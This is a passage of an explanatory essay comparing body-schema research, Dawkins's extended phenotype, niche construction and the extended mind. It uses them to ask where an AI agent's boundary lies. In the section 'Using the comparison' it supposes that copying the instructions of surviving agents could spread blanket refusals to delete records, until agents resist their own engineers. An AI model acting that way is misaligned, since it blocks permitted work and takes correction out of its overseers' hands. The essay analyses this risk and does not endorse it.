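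*Artificial limb representation in amputees* (2018) found that the more people used a prosthesis, the more strongly the hand areas of the visual brain responded to pictures of prostheses, including hooks. This seems to conflict with the later result, but the two are compatible because the earlier study measured how strongly an area responds and the later one measured the pattern of the response. The areas that respond to hands overlap with areas that respond to tools, so a strong response there doesn't show whether the brain treats a prosthesis as a hand or as a tool.

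Makin and Krakauer report a similar result for London litter pickers, who use a gripping tool all day at work. Their brains showed a *larger* difference between the tool and a hand than novices' brains did. Makin and Krakauer think this makes sense, because a tool doesn't work like a hand and a skilled user needs to keep track of how it differs.

They concede that these scans tested what people see, and that the parts of the brain that control movement might treat the tool differently. This matters because the body schema is supposed to guide movement, and the people in the scanner were looking at pictures. So the scans don't refute the claim that a prosthesis enters the body schema, but they do count against the simpler idea that the more someone uses a tool, the more the brain treats it as a body part.

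### Control without ownership

People can control something without feeling that it is part of them. Psychologists ask about the two separately. Felt control, or the sense of agency, is the feeling of causing and directing a movement. Felt ownership is the feeling that a thing belongs to one's own body.

Jahanian Najafabadi and colleagues asked people about felt control and felt ownership after practice with the virtual gripper, on a scale from −3 to +3 where an average above +1 counts as having the feeling. Felt control averaged 1.7 and felt ownership 0.0. Their title can give the opposite impression, because it says that ownership emerged and agency did not. It refers to a weak tendency for people whose judgments of touch changed more to report more ownership, which fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Felt control was high for nearly everyone, so it had little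 room to vary with other measures.

The gap also appears with a real object. In *Age-related differences in embodying a tool under visual deprivation*, Jahanian Najafabadi and Hommel (2026) gave 43 blindfolded adults a 120 cm cane. Each person used it to find a wooden block on a table and, separately, to walk around a room. The scale ran from −50 to +50, with a threshold of +17.

| Group and task | Felt ownership | Felt control |
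|---|---|---|
| Younger adults, finding the block | −8.5 | 32.6 |
| Younger adults, walking | 7.5 | 34.8 |
| Older adults, finding the block | −0.3 | 24.1 |
| Older adults, walking | 16.6 | 19.0 |

Felt control was above the threshold every time, but felt ownership never was. In the last row, the older adults felt the least control while walking but came closest to feeling that the cane was part of them. This could be chance, since there were only 16 older adults, and they also had half as much practice time for safety reasons. But it doesn't support the idea that ownership grows with control. In the rubber hand illusion, by contrast, people feel ownership without control.

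Ratings depend on how people understand the questions, so some researchers measure sweating instead. A threat to one's own hand makes the skin sweat slightly, which changes how well it conducts electricity. *The dynamic bodily self across lifespan* (Jahanian Najafabadi, Longo and Liepelt, 2026) describes an experiment in which this response changed when a threat approached a mechanical grabber that a person had been using. In another, long practice with a tool increased the distance from the body at which an approaching object set off the response.

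This is the closest research on tools comes to the second half of Dennett's principle, "control and care for". Sweating is part of getting ready to defend something, but people also get ready to defend things that are plainly not parts of them. The owner of a new car may well sweat when a shopping trolley rolls towards it. A convincing version of the test would compare the tool with an object that the person values but isn't using.

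### Adding a stick to a robot's model of its arm

In a robot, there need be no dispute about whether the stick has joined the body schema, because an engineer can open the program and look. Suppose a simple robot has an upper arm 30 cm long and a forearm 25 cm long, moving on a flat table. If $a$ is the angle of the shoulder and $b$ the angle of the elbow, the robot's model of its arm puts the hand at

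$$x = 30\cos a + 25\cos(a+b), \qquad y = 30\sin a + 25\sin(a+b),$$

measured in centimetres from the shoulder. The robot can learn that it is holding a stick as follows:

1. It holds its arm straight out along the $x$ direction. The model predicts that the hand is at (55, 0), and the camera agrees.
2. It grips a 40 cm stick in line with the forearm and watches the far end. The camera finds the end at (95, 0), which is 40 cm from the prediction.
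3. It bends its elbow to a right angle. The model predicts (30, 25), but the camera finds the end of the stick at (30, 65).
4. It compares the errors. They are (40, 0) and (0, 40), so both point along the forearm, and a forearm 40 cm longer would explain both. If someone had knocked the camera sideways, the error would have pointed in the same direction both times.
5. It changes the 25 in its model to 65. An object 80 cm away, which used to be out of reach, is now reachable with the elbow bent at about 71 degrees.
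6. When it puts the stick down, its predictions for the hand are suddenly 40 cm too far out, and it changes the number back.

A real robot would use many more positions, because its camera and joints are never exact, and would need the stick's angle as well as its length. If no single length and angle fitted the errors, the stick would probably be loose or bending. Industrial robots have long used a simpler version, in which an engineer types in the position of the tool's tip. But a robot needs the whole stick in its model to avoid knocking things over.

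After step 5, the stick is as much a part of the robot's body schema as the forearm, because one number covers both. But the schema and the boundary set by control can still differ. If the stick snaps in half, the model will still include the missing half until the robot next checks its predictions. If the robot can switch a lamp on and off by radio, it has complete control over the lamp, but a model of the arm doesn't include the lamp.

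The shoe-shop agent's nearest equivalent to a body schema is the record it keeps of its servers and subagents. An engineer could read that record to see what the agent will try to use next, but it would be a poor guide to what the agent controls. It might list a server that has since shut down and omit a subagent's helper that nobody reported.

### A checklist for calling a tool incorporated

The disputes over rakes and prostheses suggest some checks to make before saying that a tool has become part of someone's body.

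1. Compare using the tool with just holding it. The strongest results in monkeys and patients depend on this difference.
2. Decide beforehand which result would count against incorporation. If the arm may seem longer or shorter, the test can hardly fail.
3. Include people who repeat the measurements without using the tool, because people get better at tests.
4. Try more than one kind of task. An effect that appears with raking and vanishes with sorting may be an effect of raking.
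5. Compare the tool with the body part itself, as the brain scans of prosthesis users did. A change in how someone judges their arm doesn't show that the brain treats the tool like an arm.
6. Ask about control and ownership separately, and don't infer either one from the other.
7. Take the tool away and measure again later. An effect that lasts 15 minutes may describe a temporary adjustment better than it describes a larger body.

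No study above passes all seven. The rake experiments pass the first but fall short on the fifth. The prosthesis scans pass the fifth, but the people scanned were not using anything at the time.

### What this does to the control rule

Someone who defines an agent as whatever it controls could say that none of this matters, because the definition doesn't mention brains. A blindfolded person with a cane controls the cane, so the cane is inside the boundary, whatever the person feels. This is consistent, but it gives up one argument for the rule, which is that it seems to match a boundary already found in nature. The rule would describe something real about people if their body schema expanded to include whatever they learned to control. The evidence for this expansion is mixed even for rakes and grabbers, and the brain scans suggest that skilled users may distinguish a tool from a hand more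 sharply than novices do.

Changing the rule to count a tool only while it is in use would fit the findings on monkeys better. A carpenter's body would then grow when they picked up a hammer and shrink when they put it down, dozens of times a day. That may be the right description for someone studying how carpenters move, but it would be a strange one for an insurer or a court. A prosthetic arm on a bedside table at night is not in use, and its owner may never have felt that it was part of their body. If stealing it is still worse than stealing a hammer of the same price, that is probably because its owner will need it in the morning.

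## Deciding whether built structures belong to their builder

Unlike a hand tool, a beaver's dam holds back water while the beaver sleeps, and it can outlast the beaver by years. Dennett put the dam inside the beaver's boundary and credited the argument to Richard Dawkins's 1982 book *The Extended Phenotype*. But Dawkins was asking which effects belong to a gene. His test has little to do with control and sometimes gives different answers from the control tests.

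### Genes with effects outside the body

A gene is a stretch of DNA that parents pass to their offspring, and its phenotype is the difference it makes, such as a longer leg or a darker coat. If one variant of a gene gives hares slightly longer legs, and longer-legged hares escape foxes more often, more of the next generation will carry that variant. Natural selection therefore works on genes indirectly, through their phenotypes. *The Extended Phenotype by Richard Dawkins* (2019) quotes Dawkins's phrase that genes are "judged by their phenotypic effects".

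The same reasoning works if the effect is outside the body. Suppose a variant leads beavers to build slightly higher dams, and beavers with deeper ponds lose fewer young to wolves. The variant spreads for the same reason as the one for longer legs. Dawkins concluded that dam height is part of the gene's phenotype, just as leg length is, and called such outside effects the extended phenotype.

Dawkins applied the idea to parasites that steer their hosts, as well as to dams and other structures. Some baculoviruses, which infect insects, make caterpillars climb before they die. Their bodies then liquefy, which helps the virus spread. *Behavioural manipulation of insect hosts by Baculoviridae* reports that deleting one gene, *egt*, from the virus that infects the moth *Lymantria dispar* disrupted the climbing, and restoring the gene brought it back. The caterpillar climbs with its own muscles,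 but a difference in the virus's genes determines whether it climbs, so on Dawkins's account the climbing is part of the virus's phenotype.

Such direct evidence is scarce, according to *Protein Tyrosine Phosphatase-Induced Hyperactivity Is a Conserved Strategy*, and a result for one virus may not hold for its relatives. *High-resolution analysis of baculovirus-induced host manipulation in the domestic silkworm, Bombyx mori* lists two viruses in which deleting *egt* reduced climbing and two in which it did not change the host's behaviour.

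Dawkins also included effects on animals that the gene's carrier never enters or touches. A cuckoo chick gets another species of bird to feed it. A pregnant mouse that smells an unfamiliar male can lose her pregnancy and soon become fertile again, which gives the male a chance to mate with her. *An evolutionary behaviorist perspective on orgasm* explains that Dawkins thought this might be an adaptation of the male as well as of the female.

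### The dam and the architect

Almost everything an animal does changes something, so Dawkins needed a limit. His criterion is that variation in the structure must affect the survival of the genes that cause the variation. This comes to three checks:

1. The structures differ from one another.
2. Differences in genes cause some of those differences.
3. The differences in the structures affect how many copies of those genes reach later generations.

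A beaver's dam belongs to the beaver if some beavers build better dams because of their genes and leave more young as a result. Birds' nests can belong to their builders in the same way. *A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution* points out that field guides to birds don't usually picture the nest of every species, although people can identify birds by their nests.

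In the 2004 article *Extended Phenotype, But Not Too Extended*, Dawkins explained why a building isn't part of its architect's extended phenotype. Buildings differ, and an architect's genes might even influence the design. But a building's success doesn't make those genes more or less common, so it fails the third check. This result depends on a fact about architects, not on a principle that separates people from beavers. If successful buildings reliably led to more children, and genes explained why some architects designed better ones, buildings would pass too.

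Yet an architect can control a building more closely than a beaver controls its dam, because the architect can move a window on the plans repeatedly before construction starts. So the criterion does not measure control, and Dennett's use of the dam needs a separate argument.

Another difference is that Dawkins's phenotypes belong to genes, whereas Dennett drew a boundary around an animal. *On the Breadth and Significance of Niche Construction* (Laland, Odling-Smee and Feldman, 2005) notes that families of beavers build dams together. A dam can therefore be part of the phenotype of genes in several beavers without being part of any one beaver. Philosophers have also used the extended phenotype to support the idea that minds extend beyond the body, but *Overextension* (2013) argues that the two theories differ too much in structure and purpose for one to support the other.

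### Turner's extended organism

In the 2000 book *The Extended Organism*, the physiologist J. Scott Turner proposed a different limit, based on what an organism uses to keep its internal conditions steady, whether or not the thing is alive. Some African termites build tall mounds that use the wind to ventilate the nest, and they keep rebuilding the mounds in ways that hold the nest's air within a certain range. For Turner, the mound works as an organ of the colony, much like a lung.

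Earthworms are a less obvious example. Laland, Odling-Smee and Feldman, drawing on Turner, explain that the worms are poorly adapted to life on land and would dry out in unaltered soil. Burrowing weakens the soil's hold on water so that the worms can draw it into their bodies, which means that part of the work of keeping a worm moist happens in the soil.

Turner's criterion is close to the regulation test but narrower, because the regulation has to serve the organism's own physiology. It seems to put a heated house inside the boundary of the people who live there, but not of the architect, who lives somewhere else. It also doesn't require people with good heating to differ genetically from people with bad heating.

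### Niche construction

Other biologists prefer to count the dam as part of the beaver's environment, not part of the beaver. Laland, Matthews and Feldman (2016), in *An introduction to niche construction theory*, define niche construction as the process by which organisms modify their own and each other's evolutionary niches, where a niche is the sum of all the selection pressures on a population. Beavers, for example, change their pond, which then affects which beavers survive. Wells, in *The extended phenotype(s)*, writes that niche construction theory places an animal's artefacts in its environment, while the extended phenotype groups them with its genes.

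The 2016 introduction names three differences between the theories:

- Dawkins's approach follows the effect of a dam on the genes for building dams. Niche construction also follows its effects on other genes, since living in a pond changes beavers' social behaviour and their vulnerability to disease.
- A dam can outlast the beavers that built it. Niche construction theory calls the changed selection pressures that later animals receive an ecological inheritance, and these animals need not be the builders' descendants.
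- The activity need not have a genetic basis or be an adaptation. For example, people who took up dairy farming created conditions that favoured genes for digesting milk in adulthood, although no gene for dairy farming was spreading.

Snails in the Negev desert eat lichen that grows beneath the surface of limestone, swallowing rock along with it and excreting the remains. According to Laland and colleagues' 2005 paper, this breaks down about one metric ton of rock per hectare each year, enough to affect the whole desert ecosystem. The soil the snails make is a by-product of feeding, so it isn't part of their extended phenotype.

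In 2004 Dawkins wrote that the term "niche construction" should be "abandoned forthwith" because it covered too much. He counted building a dam as engineering, but not changing the soil by accident. The philosopher Kim Sterelny similarly distinguished organisms' "mere effects" on the environment from their ability to control it. Laland, Odling-Smee and Feldman accepted that selection can shape an adaptation in ways it doesn't shape a by-product, which is why a weaverbird's nest has more structure than a pile of debris. But they objected to the word "mere", because by-products can matter just as much to later evolution. Their best example is the oxygen that bacteria released into the atmosphere.

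In *The Niche Construction Perspective* (Scott-Phillips, Laland and colleagues, 2014), four sceptics and one supporter tried to work out what they disagreed about. They all agreed that niche construction happens. The supporter thought it was an evolutionary process in its own right, but the sceptics thought it only changes the conditions under which natural selection works, as a change of climate does. The sceptics also said the theory had not yet predicted anything that standard theory couldn't explain.

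We can draw a boundary without settling this dispute, since both sides describe the same ponds and beavers. Sterelny's distinction is more useful. The snails have a huge effect on the desert, but there is no sign that they adjust how much soil they make or would act to restore lost soil. If control were defined by effects alone, they would count as one of the largest agents in the Negev.

### Where control gives a different answer

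The table applies the three ways of deciding what belongs inside a boundary to five examples. "Control" here means that the agent can make a thing turn out in different ways. Niche construction isn't in the table because it treats any of the five that affect selection as changes to the environment.

| Thing | Extended phenotype | Extended organism | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beaver's dam | In | In, because it keeps the water around the lodge steady | In |
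| An architect's building | Out | Out for the architect, in for residents who heat it | In while the architect directs the work |
| A drawing on a steamed-up window | Out | Out | In until it fades |
| A caterpillar's climbing, steered by a virus | In | Probably out | Out for a single virus |
| Soil made by desert snails | Out | Out | Out |

Whoever makes the drawing on the window chooses every line, so it could carry many bits of control, but it doesn't affect anyone's genes or physiology. Adding Dennett's "care for" criterion would exclude the drawing too, because nobody tries to preserve it.

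The caterpillar is a harder case because the virus seems to control it but has zero empowerment over its climbing. An experimenter can get a different result by deleting *egt*, but a virus carrying the gene has no other action available, so it can't leave its caterpillar on the ground. The control test compares different actions by one agent, whereas Dawkins compares different genes in a population. A beaver passes both tests, since its genes affect how it builds and it can also put a branch in different places.

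This difference matters to anyone using a control test to find out who is responsible for what a system does. Like the virus, an orchestrator that always gives the same orders can score zero and still cause its subagents' behavior. To find such an orchestrator, an engineer would have to change it and watch the subagents, as the researchers changed the virus.

### What AI agents build

AI agents already build a great deal. Lopopolo's *Harness engineering* describes a software product at OpenAI that reached about a million lines in five months, including the tests, documentation and internal tools. Codex, the company's coding agent, wrote every line while people steered the work.

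*Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares such agents to beavers. It describes Anthropic's Claude Code as a niche constructor because the agent reshapes the codebases it works on, which changes what it can do there later. This comparison treats the code as part of the agent's environment, but a control test would often count it as part of the agent, since an agent with permission to edit a file can change any line in it.

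Some of what AI systems leave behind looks more like the snails' soil. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that text written by language models ends up in the training data of later models. Later models may then adapt to a world that earlier ones partly made. A model answering a customer's email has no control over this, even if its reply eventually helps to train its successor.

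The simulation in *TerraLingua* (2026) is closer to the dam. AI agents on a grid could make lasting objects such as notes and signposts, and some left markers that other agents later used to navigate and gather food. Later agents could also revise what earlier ones had written, so customs could build up over generations. These objects are an ecological inheritance that affected agents who had no part in making them.

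### What would play the part of the gene?

None of these comparisons shows that the code is an extended phenotype, because Dawkins's criterion requires something that gets copied, with variations, and becomes more or less common because of what it builds. He was open to things other than genes meeting this criterion. The biologist John Maynard Smith, reviewing *The Extended Phenotype* (1982) in the *London Review of Books*, explained Dawkins's logical point that anything that can replicate accurately can be expected to generate phenotypes that ensure its own survival.

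One candidate is a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) compares weights to DNA. A neuron and a liver cell have the same DNA but use different parts of it, and similarly, the same model can act as different agents given different instructions and documents. On this comparison, the shoe-shop agent and its forty subagents would be like cells of one body if they all ran on the same model. *Darwin's LLMs* suggests that the replicator is smaller than a whole model and consists of the weight patterns that make developers more likely to copy it.

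If two shops run on the same model and one has a better customer database, the model's weights can't explain the difference, but the shops' instructions might. Suppose a company runs 100 shops on one model, and half of the agents are instructed to back up the database. Each year, 5% of the shops with that instruction fail, compared with 20% of those without it. The company replaces each failed shop by copying the instructions of a randomly chosen survivor.

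After one year, about 47.5 shops with the line and 40 without it have survived, so 54% of the instructions that the company copies include the line. The ratio of shops with the line to shops without it grows each year by a factor of 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.19. After ten years it is about 5.6 to 1, and 85% of the shops have the line.

This example passes all three checks. The databases differ, the instructions cause the difference, and the state of the databases affects how many copies of the instructions exist. The backed-up database is therefore an extended phenotype of one line of text, not of the model, which is the same in every shop.

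Suppose that an employee notices the first failure and adds the line to all 100 sets of instructions that afternoon. The databases get better much faster, but through the employee's correction rather than selection, much as an architect might change a design after seeing a roof collapse. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) distinguishes these kinds of change. In Darwinian evolution, selection works among existing variants. In Lamarckian evolution, later models or agents inherit improvements that earlier ones learned. In agent-directed evolution, the agents also control where the search for improvements goes. Most business software probably improves more through corrections like the employee's than through selection, since few companies would wait ten years for their shops to fail.

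### Is anything selected and inherited?

Selection is common in AI because developers test many models and keep the ones that do best. *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) argues that heritable variation is missing, since many AI systems are single models that can't generate variants of themselves.

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) describes experiments with language models that copied themselves, using either their code or their weights as the genome. With code, selection made the models better at copying themselves, though most mutations were lethal. With weights, mutations broke the replicator, and populations either collapsed or switched off their own mutation, which no living organism can do. One sterile replicator that used almost no resources drove its whole population extinct. The paper concludes that a language model can be a Darwinian replicator, but that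 large, capable models are not on a path to becoming one.

For now, people do most of the selecting. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) predicts that, at least at first, they will decide which AI systems get computing power and therefore which lineages grow. Extended phenotypes can still evolve under human selection, just as farmers have bred sheep for their wool for thousands of years. But human selection affects which structures spread. A database that pleases the company will lead to more copies of the instructions behind it, even if it makes the agent's own work harder.

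Software also breaks the distinction biology can usually draw between the genes an animal inherits and the structures it builds. Young beavers inherit genes but build their own dams. A company, however, can copy the shop agent's order-handling code into another shop, mistakes included, without copying the agent. The code then acts as both the dam and the gene. If an agent instead copies its own weights and trains the copy further, the resulting model is more like a child than a dam.

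### Using the comparison

Dawkins's criterion is about populations over generations, so it doesn't apply to a shop agent that exists only once and that nobody copies. For an engineer deciding which servers to switch off, a control test is more useful in that case because the engineer can run it on the agent itself.

The biology is more useful for predicting what agents will defend. Laland, Matthews and Feldman note that building a nest creates selection for defending, maintaining and regulating it. Something similar could happen to the company with 100 shops. If it always copies the instructions of shops whose databases survive, it will favour a line about backups, but also, equally, a line telling agents to refuse every request to delete customer records. After enough rounds, its agents could resist its own engineers, although nobody wanted this. The company's choice of what to copy would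 then have produced both the control and the care in Dennett's principle.

Niche construction also gives the engineer a reason to look beyond control when an agent shuts down. A control test run the next day would show that the agent controls nothing, but its code, price lists and supplier notes could still be there, and other programs may depend on them. The next agent to run the shop will start from these files, so the engineer should check them before switching that agent on.

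## Deciding whether an outside resource is part of the mind

Losing its notes on suppliers might hurt the shoe-shop agent's trading more than losing a server would. People also keep much of what they know outside their heads, in diaries, phones and shopping lists. Some philosophers argue that such things can literally be part of a person's mind, a thesis called the extended mind. This thesis seems close to saying that an agent includes whatever it controls, but its tests are mostly about what a person can rely on.

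### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, begin with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape 90 degrees in the imagination takes about a second. Turning it on the screen with a button takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to choose the button, and players often do this just to find out whether a shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a future player with a brain implant that turns shapes as fast as the button does. They think the implant's work would clearly be part of the player's thinking. The button does the same work, so they see no reason to treat it differently just because it is outside the skull.

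Their general rule is now known as the parity principle. If a part of the world does a job that we would readily call thinking if it happened in someone's head, then it is part of that person's thinking while it does the job.

They then apply this to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and always carries a notebook in which he writes down whatever he learns. He looks up the address and walks to the same place. The argument goes like this:

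1. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she thought about it, because the information was in her memory, ready for use.
2. What makes information a belief is the role it plays in guiding what someone thinks and does.
3. The address in the notebook plays the same role for Otto.
4. So Otto also believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked it up, and part of that belief was in the notebook.

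If Otto had written "51st Street" by mistake, his brain could be exactly the same and he would have a different belief.

The most common reply is that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers answer that we could equally say that Inga believed only that the address was in her memory. In both cases this lengthens the explanation without explaining anything more. That seems right as long as Otto uses the notebook without thinking about it. But he must sometimes think about the notebook itself, such as when he can't find it, whereas Inga never has to find her memory before using it.

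Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto's case a clear one:

- **Constant availability.** Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it would be relevant.
- **Easy access.** He can get the information without difficulty.
- **Automatic trust.** He believes what he reads there without checking it.
- **Past endorsement.** He consciously accepted the information at some point, and it is in the notebook because he did.

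Clark and Chalmers doubted that information must have been consciously endorsed in the past to count as a belief, since people may acquire some beliefs without ever consciously accepting them. In *Memento's Revenge*, Clark gives only the other three criteria, which are that the resource is reliably available, that it is easy to access, and that the person automatically trusts what it provides. He thinks a brain implant would meet these criteria but a book in his home library would not. Google on a phone would also fail, because people don't automatically believe what they find there.

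### Access without control, and control without access

The first three conditions concern how information gets from the notebook to Otto, whereas control concerns how far Otto can determine what the notebook contains. Past endorsement is the closest of the four to control, because Otto put the information there, but it concerns what he once did, not what he can do now.

The two tests can therefore disagree. Suppose Otto's daughter laminates the pages of his notebook so that he can't spoil them. He still carries the notebook, finds things in it easily and trusts it, and he accepted every entry when he wrote it. Under Clark and Chalmers's conditions, it is as much a part of his mind as before. But he can no longer change a word, so he has zero bits of control over its contents.

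The opposite case is a press officer who can rewrite any page of a company's website but believes none of its content. The website is well inside the boundary defined by what the press officer controls, yet it is not part of the press officer's beliefs.

Inga's own memory is more like the laminated notebook than the website, because she can't decide to forget the address or to remember 51st Street instead. A control test applied only to the contents of her memory would put much of it outside her, which is a bad result for a test of where a person ends. Such a test could also mislead an engineer. If the shop agent looks up every price in a table it can't edit, a control test puts the table outside the agent, even though changing the table would change what the agent does as surely as changing its instructions would.

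The philosopher Keith Butler argued against the extended mind in 1998 on the grounds that the brain always makes the final choice, so only processes in the brain belong to the real thinking system. Clark replies that the same test would exclude much of the brain too. If the frontal lobes made the final choice, everything stored elsewhere in the brain would be outside the mind, and if no part of the brain made it, there would be no mind left. This reply doesn't refute the control rule, because Butler's test identifies the part that does the controlling, while the control rule identifies what that part controls. It is still a reminder that much of a person neither controls other parts nor is controlled by them.

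### The charge that coupling isn't enough

*Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, by Adams and Aizawa, accuses Clark of a fallacy, concluding that a thing is part of the thinking because it interacts closely with a thinker. The paper opens with a joke about a pencil that thought that 2 + 2 = 4 "because it was coupled to the mathematician." Nerves interact closely with the muscles they move but are not parts of them.

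Adams and Maher, in *Cognitive Spread*, deny that the main argument for the extended mind makes this mistake, and Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, also defends the thesis. The argument about Otto rests on more than closeness, because it depends on the notebook doing the same job as a memory. A rock that Otto always carried and trusted would not qualify, contrary to what Adams and Aizawa suggest, because it doesn't hold any addresses.

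Still, they can fairly ask why doing the same job should be enough to make something part of the mind. They want a "mark of the cognitive", something that separates thinking from everything else, and propose that thinking must involve meaning that doesn't come from convention. The ink marks "53rd" mean what they do because people have agreed on it, whereas the activity of Inga's brain cells has its meaning without any such agreement.

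Clark replies by imagining Martians who store pictures of printed words in their heads and read them later. We would surely call this memory, although the words have their meaning by convention. Adams and Aizawa answer that Clark has overlooked a difference. A drawing and a mental image of that drawing may get their meanings in different ways, even if convention settles what the drawing means. They also make clear that they exclude only processes with no unconventional meaning at all. Otto's reading of his notebook includes plenty of brain activity, so it passes if we treat Otto and the notebook as one process, and the notebook fails if we treat it as a process of its own. Whether to treat them as one process is what the two sides disagree about, so the test can't settle it. (Others have tried Markov blankets as the mark: Kirchhoff and Kiverstein (2019), in *How to determine the boundaries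 of the mind*, think they work, while Menary and Gillett (2022), in *Markov blankets do not demarcate the boundaries of the mind*, do not.)

Adams and Aizawa have a better argument from psychology. Human memory has regular patterns, such as better recall of the first and last items on a list, that notebooks lack. Clark accepts that the mechanisms differ but thinks this doesn't matter, since the information guides Otto's behaviour in the same way once he has it. Each side seems right about a different task. A psychologist studying recall would learn little from Otto's notebook, but someone who wants to predict which street Otto will walk to has to read it.

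The nerve and muscle example is a bigger problem for the control rule than for Clark, because a nerve controls a muscle as well as interacting with it, and the muscle still isn't part of the nerve. Defining an agent as whatever it controls isn't a fallacy, since a definition is not an inference, but we need a reason to adopt the definition. Clark and Chalmers support their view with the parity principle, which starts from something everyone already counts as part of the mind and looks for other things that do the same job. A defender of the control rule could start from the arm in the same way. That may work for a prosthetic hand, but it works less well for employees, who do many things that an arm doesn't.

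### Too much mind

Another objection is that the extended mind thesis counts too much as part of the mind, a problem known as cognitive bloat. *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (Rupert, 2004) gives the example of a telephone directory service. Otto can call the operator whenever he needs a number, gets it easily and believes it at once. By the first three conditions, he already knows the phone number of everyone in the directory, which is absurd.

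Requiring past endorsement would solve this problem, since Otto has never accepted most of those numbers. But Rupert argues that this remedy undermines the thesis, because conscious acceptance happens inside the head. The head would then have a special status, and it would be simpler to say that Otto's mind is in his head and uses a notebook. On this rival view, which Rupert calls embedded cognition, people depend heavily on their surroundings when they think, but those surroundings are not part of their minds.

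The philosopher William Lycan suggested to Rupert a different repair, counting only records that the person caused to exist. But Rupert points out that someone can create an enormous database with one keystroke.

Leaving out past endorsement also has the odd result that the less a person checks information, the more their mind contains. Clark could exclude Google because people were wary of it, but someone who believes whatever a chatbot tells them would have a much larger mind than a more careful person with the same phone.

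Cognitive bloat is partly the same problem as the growth of a control-defined agent. Both come from consistently applying a generous rule, which then includes things that hardly anyone would include, such as the directory or a person's shadow. But a million people can have the same directory in their minds without getting in each other's way, whereas two agents that give separate orders to one server each reduce the other's control, so control-defined agents limit each other's size in a way that extended minds mostly don't. Cognitive bloat also involves a false claim, that Otto knows a stranger's number, while an agent that gains control of a thousand servers can do more than before, even if "larger" is the wrong word for it.

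The remedies for bloat only partly carry over:

- Constant availability does. Requiring control to be dependable over a long period would keep out a hotel light switch or a server rented for one morning.
- Easy access carries over as a limit on effort. An agent that has to spend hours persuading someone each time would not have that person inside its boundary.
- Automatic trust works the wrong way round. Clark says that if Otto became suspicious and started checking his notebook, it would stop being part of his mind. When the shop agent checks its subagents more often, its control over them increases.
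- Past endorsement becomes the requirement that the agent chose or made the thing. This would exclude a shadow, but it fails in the way that Lycan's repair does, because an orchestrator can start a thousand subagents with one command.

None of these conditions limits how far an agent's boundary can grow. They exclude accidental and passing control, but an agent that deliberately acquires dependable, easy control over more and more things would meet every condition that carries over.

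### Applying the thesis to generative AI

Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, asked the reverse question, whether a language model can have an extended mind. They built "Digital Andy", which answers questions in the manner of Clark himself. They split 58 of his publications, nearly a million words, into passages, and a program converted each passage into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. When someone asks a question, the software converts it into numbers too, finds the 5 or 20 passages (depending on passage length) with the closest numbers, and gives them to the model with the question. The model itself never changes, so its apparent knowledge of Clark's work comes largely from the database.

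Smart and colleagues conclude that Digital Andy is not an extended system, although its use of a database resembles Otto's use of his notebook. A control test would also exclude the database, because the software searches it before the model produces any text, and nothing the model writes changes the database. Otto, by contrast, decides when to open his notebook and writes in it.

Most of the other recent work is about people who use AI. *AI-Extended Moral Agency?* (Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues, 2025) discusses "AI-extenders", devices that do a substantial part of someone's thinking. Its example is a taxi driver who always follows a navigation app and knows the city very well with it but hardly at all without it. Telakivi and colleagues warn that whether the app is part of her thinking and whether it is part of *her*, as an agent, are separate questions. The second depends on whether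 she is in control or the app is manipulating her.

An AI system that writes fits the notebook model less well, because it produces things its user never thought of. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, propose the word "midtended" for such cases, which fall between what a person intends internally and what an external extension produces. Rivera-Novoa and Duarte Arias (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Extended Cognition in Science Learning Contexts*, worry that generative AI may reduce students' own thinking. A tool can satisfy the parity principle by doing the same job as a student's mind and still leave the student with less to do.

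### When the assistant extends into the person

Suppose Hana runs a small charity with an AI assistant. It keeps her notes, summarises applications, suggests each week which of two projects to fund, and writes to the project she picks. Hana could call the assistant an extension of herself. We could equally call her an extension of the assistant, since she supplies facts it lacks and signs the cheques it can't. Schneider (2024) also takes this second view, arguing that many people are becoming nodes in a global brain network.

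| Criterion | Is the assistant part of Hana? | Is Hana part of the assistant? |
|---|---|---|
| Clark's three conditions | Yes, if she trusts it without checking | No, because she can take hours to answer, though its file of her past answers may be |
| Adding past endorsement | Only the notes she dictated | No |
| Adams and Aizawa's mark | No | No |
| Lack of autonomy, as in an AI-extender | Yes, if it never acts on its own initiative | No |
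| Control above 0.5 bits | Yes, if it reliably does as she says | Yes, if she reliably follows its suggestions |

Clark and Chalmers accept that two minds can extend into each other. They think one partner in an unusually close couple could hold some of the other's beliefs, and mention the basketball coach John Wooden, whose wife remembered people's names for him. Both minds can extend this way because each contains only some of what the other knows.

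The control rule has more difficulty because it puts whole things inside the boundary, and Hana and the assistant can't each be wholly inside the other. If both pass the threshold, we can either treat them as a single agent with two members or compare them to decide which one directs the other. Researchers who study distributed cognition would find the single agent natural. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* explains that these researchers look at how people and their tools think together, whereas the extended mind view starts from one individual.

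Comparing them is difficult because Hana's orders may reflect the assistant's suggestions. Suppose the assistant writes to the project Hana chose 95% of the time, and she follows its suggestion 95% of the time. Someone who checked only her orders would conclude that she has 0.71 bits of control over who gets the money. But if a researcher replaced the assistant's suggestions with random ones, the suggested project would still get the money 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% of the time, which gives the suggestions 0.55 bits of control. Much of Hana's control consists of passing on a choice that the assistant made.

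Hana could stop reading the assistant's suggestions, while the assistant can't ignore her orders, and a test of potential control would count this in her favour. This advantage may not last, though, because AI-extenders can also weaken their users' own abilities, as Telakivi and colleagues note. After five years, Hana might find it as hard to compare two applications by herself as the taxi driver would to find an address without the app.

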